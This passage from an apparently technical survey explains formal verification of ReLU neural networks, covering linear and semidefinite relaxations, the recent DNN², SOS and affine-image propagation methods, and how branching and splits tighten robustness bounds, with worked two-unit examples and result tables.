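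Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem in general either. If a method can handle at most a fixed share of a network's layers at once, say 90%, one can insert layers that pass their values on unchanged until no group of layers it relaxes together reaches from one half of the original network into the other. Only a joint relaxation of all the layers is always exact, and finding it is as hard as the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

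### Tracking products with semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation keeps the condition h·h̄ = 0, which the mixed-integer model replaces with a 0-1 variable. The relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two values in the network, such as h₁h₂ or x₁², so the condition becomes a linear equation in these variables.

Requiring each new variable to equal the actual product would make the problem non-convex again. The relaxation instead requires the square of every weighted sum to be non-negative when calculated from the product variables. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. In effect, the relaxation averages several made-up computations, and the product equations have to hold only on average.

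The two-unit example shows what this gains. The ReLU conditions give h₁² = h₁(x₁ + x₂) and h₂² = h₂(x₁ − x₂). Writing s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂, adding the two equations and rearranging gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2

So s − x₁ is at most √2, and s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Each step still holds when the products are only averages, so the semidefinite relaxation gives this bound too. This bound is below the linear program's 3 but above the true maximum of 2.

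The relaxation reaches 2.41 by averaging two computations that each violate the ReLU equations but whose errors cancel. One has the input (1, 1) and outputs of about (1.71, 0.71), and the other has the input (1, −1) and outputs of about (0.71, 1.71). In both, one complement is about 0.71 and the other is about −0.29, so the average of h̄₁h̄₂ is about −0.21. This average can't be negative for actual ReLUs, because their complements are never negative.

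Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, use a relaxation that also requires products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative. This excludes the point above and so lowers the bound. They illustrate the effect with the same pair of units. The relaxation is called doubly non-negative because it restricts both the squares of weighted sums and the individual products.

On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, their method matched the exact MILP answer 95% of the time. The relaxation itself was exact in all but two of their random instances, but the fast solver sometimes stopped at a local optimum. The solver saves time by storing the matrix of products in compressed form, which makes the problem non-convex again. Its answer is a valid bound only if a separate check confirms that it is globally optimal.

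That check currently requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original. The standard solver, which needs no such check, ran out of memory on a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven units. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays this accurate on larger, trained networks.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove exactness for a restricted class of networks with one hidden layer. Their relaxation looks for a proof that "bound minus output" is non-negative, using sums of squares of polynomials and multiples of the network's constraints. Semidefinite programming can search for such a proof. The relaxation is exact under these conditions:

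- Each unstable unit shares inputs with at most one other unstable unit.
- The shared inputs affect both units through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor.
- Whatever value the shared part takes, each unit's private inputs can still make it active or inactive.

The theorem also restricts the quantity to be maximised. A typical network is far from meeting these assumptions, since every unit in a layer may use every input. Even the two-unit example does not meet them, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are different combinations of the shared inputs.

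### A semidefinite method that works on larger networks

Semidefinite relaxations are especially useful when the allowed changes form a Euclidean ball, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A box around the ball is a very loose approximation, because in n dimensions the corners of the smallest such box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For an image of 784 pixels, they are 28 times as far.

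Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this loss in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. The first layer's weights turn the ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which ordinary methods replace with a separate range for each unit. The new method keeps the ellipsoid and looks for a linear lower bound on the ReLUs' contribution that only has to hold on the part of the ellipsoid within the units' ranges. The bound can be tighter because it has to hold on a smaller set.

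Finding the best bound of this kind would require solving a large semidefinite program. Chiu and colleagues replace its main condition with a stricter one, based on a matrix's row sums, that a graphics processor can check quickly. The bounds remain valid but may be somewhat looser. The method then carries them backwards through the layers, as CROWN does.

The table shows the share of images that each method verified for two image classifiers. Methods that use branching had 150 seconds per image. The upper limit on the share that could be verified comes from an attack.

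| Method | Digits, normal training | Colour photos, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One line per side, optimised slopes | 3% | 0.5% |
| The same, with branching and cuts | 30.5% | 13.5% |
| New method, no branching | 69% | 39.5% |
| New method, with branching | 86.5% | 49% |
| Upper limit | 98% | 63.5% |

The new method without branching beats the older one with branching and cuts on both networks. The tests use Euclidean balls, so they don't show how the method would compare on boxes, where the older methods are already much more effective.

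### What a split does to the other units

Splitting a unit removes that unit's relaxation error. It also excludes some inputs, which can narrow the ranges of the other units. The example of Mao and colleagues, where the true minimum is 1, shows both effects.

Before any split, g₁ ranges from −3 to 2. Suppose the verifier splits on the second unit. When g₂ ≥ 0, g₁ can't exceed 1 because g₁ + g₂ = −2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1, so H for the first unit falls from 2 to 1. The table shows the lower bound on the output in each case, using triangles with updated ranges or the joint hull of the layer.

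| Case | Bound from triangles | Bound from joint hull |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0 |
| g₂ ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g₂ ≥ 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| g₂ ≥ 0 and g₁ ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g₂ ≥ 0 and g₁ ≥ 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the verifier did not update the range after the first split and kept H = 2, the triangle bound for g₂ ≥ 0 would still be 0. With the second split, both relaxations give the exact minimum, although some units in the later layer are still unstable.

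Proving that the output stays above 0.4 takes one split with the joint hull and two with the triangles. Mao and colleagues prove that finding exact bounds by branching never takes more cases with joint hulls than with single-unit relaxations. Their comparison assumes that the single-unit method continues until every unit is stable. Practical verifiers stop as soon as the bound is good enough, and each case takes longer with joint hulls, so fewer cases don't guarantee a faster proof.

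A split doesn't always tighten the bound immediately. In the example where h₁ + h₂ has a true maximum of 2, splitting on the second unit leaves the triangle bound at 3 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, because the first unit still has its full range. At the input (1, −1), the relaxation allows h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. The bound drops to 2 only after a further split on the first unit.

The choice of unit therefore matters. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* proposes choosing it by the relaxation error at the input where the relaxed network appears to fail. Suppose one unit has a range of [−2, 18] and g = 8 at that input, and another has a range of [−4, 4] and g = 0. The top side of the triangle is 1 above the true output for the first unit and 2 above it for the second. If both affect the output equally, the rule picks the second, although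 its range is much narrower. The rule ignores errors from the lower lines because the verifier can reduce those by adjusting the slopes.

The results were mixed. On a deep network for colour photos, the new rule reduced the average number of cases to 8, from 1,699 with a standard rule. On a wide network, it raised the average from 33,533 to 52,884, although the median fell from 5 to 4. A few very hard images dominate the averages, and a rule that usually works well can still do badly on them.

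### How leading verifiers combine these methods

The leading verifiers of 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on simple bounds and fast branching. A prominent example is α,β-CROWN, which the paper on counterexample-guided branching calls state of the art and builds on. α,β-CROWN tightens CROWN's bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines, and it processes thousands of branch-and-bound cases in parallel on a GPU.

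Each split adds a constraint such as g ≥ 0, which the verifier handles with an extra multiplier in the bound. A linear program with full triangles could give a tighter bound in each case, but standard LP solvers run on CPUs and are too slow for so many cases.

Chiu and colleagues describe verifiers that add cuts to this core and others that use clipping to remove parts of the region they are searching. Some branching verifiers have also used joint constraints on several units since at least 2022. In the tests on Euclidean balls, the cuts raised the share of verified images by at most 1.5 percentage points over branching alone.

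The 2026 methods do most of their extra computation before the first split. Shmuel and Katz compute joint bounds only once, at the start of the search. Chiu and colleagues calculate the most computationally demanding part of their semidefinite bound for the original problem and reuse it in every case. Each new case also starts from the multipliers of the case it came from, so a few more steps are enough to adapt the bound.

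Larger allowed changes remain difficult for methods based on linear relaxations. More units become unstable, their triangles grow, and the number of possible cases rises quickly. As a result, Chiu and colleagues report, adding branching, cuts or clipping typically helps less as the radius increases.
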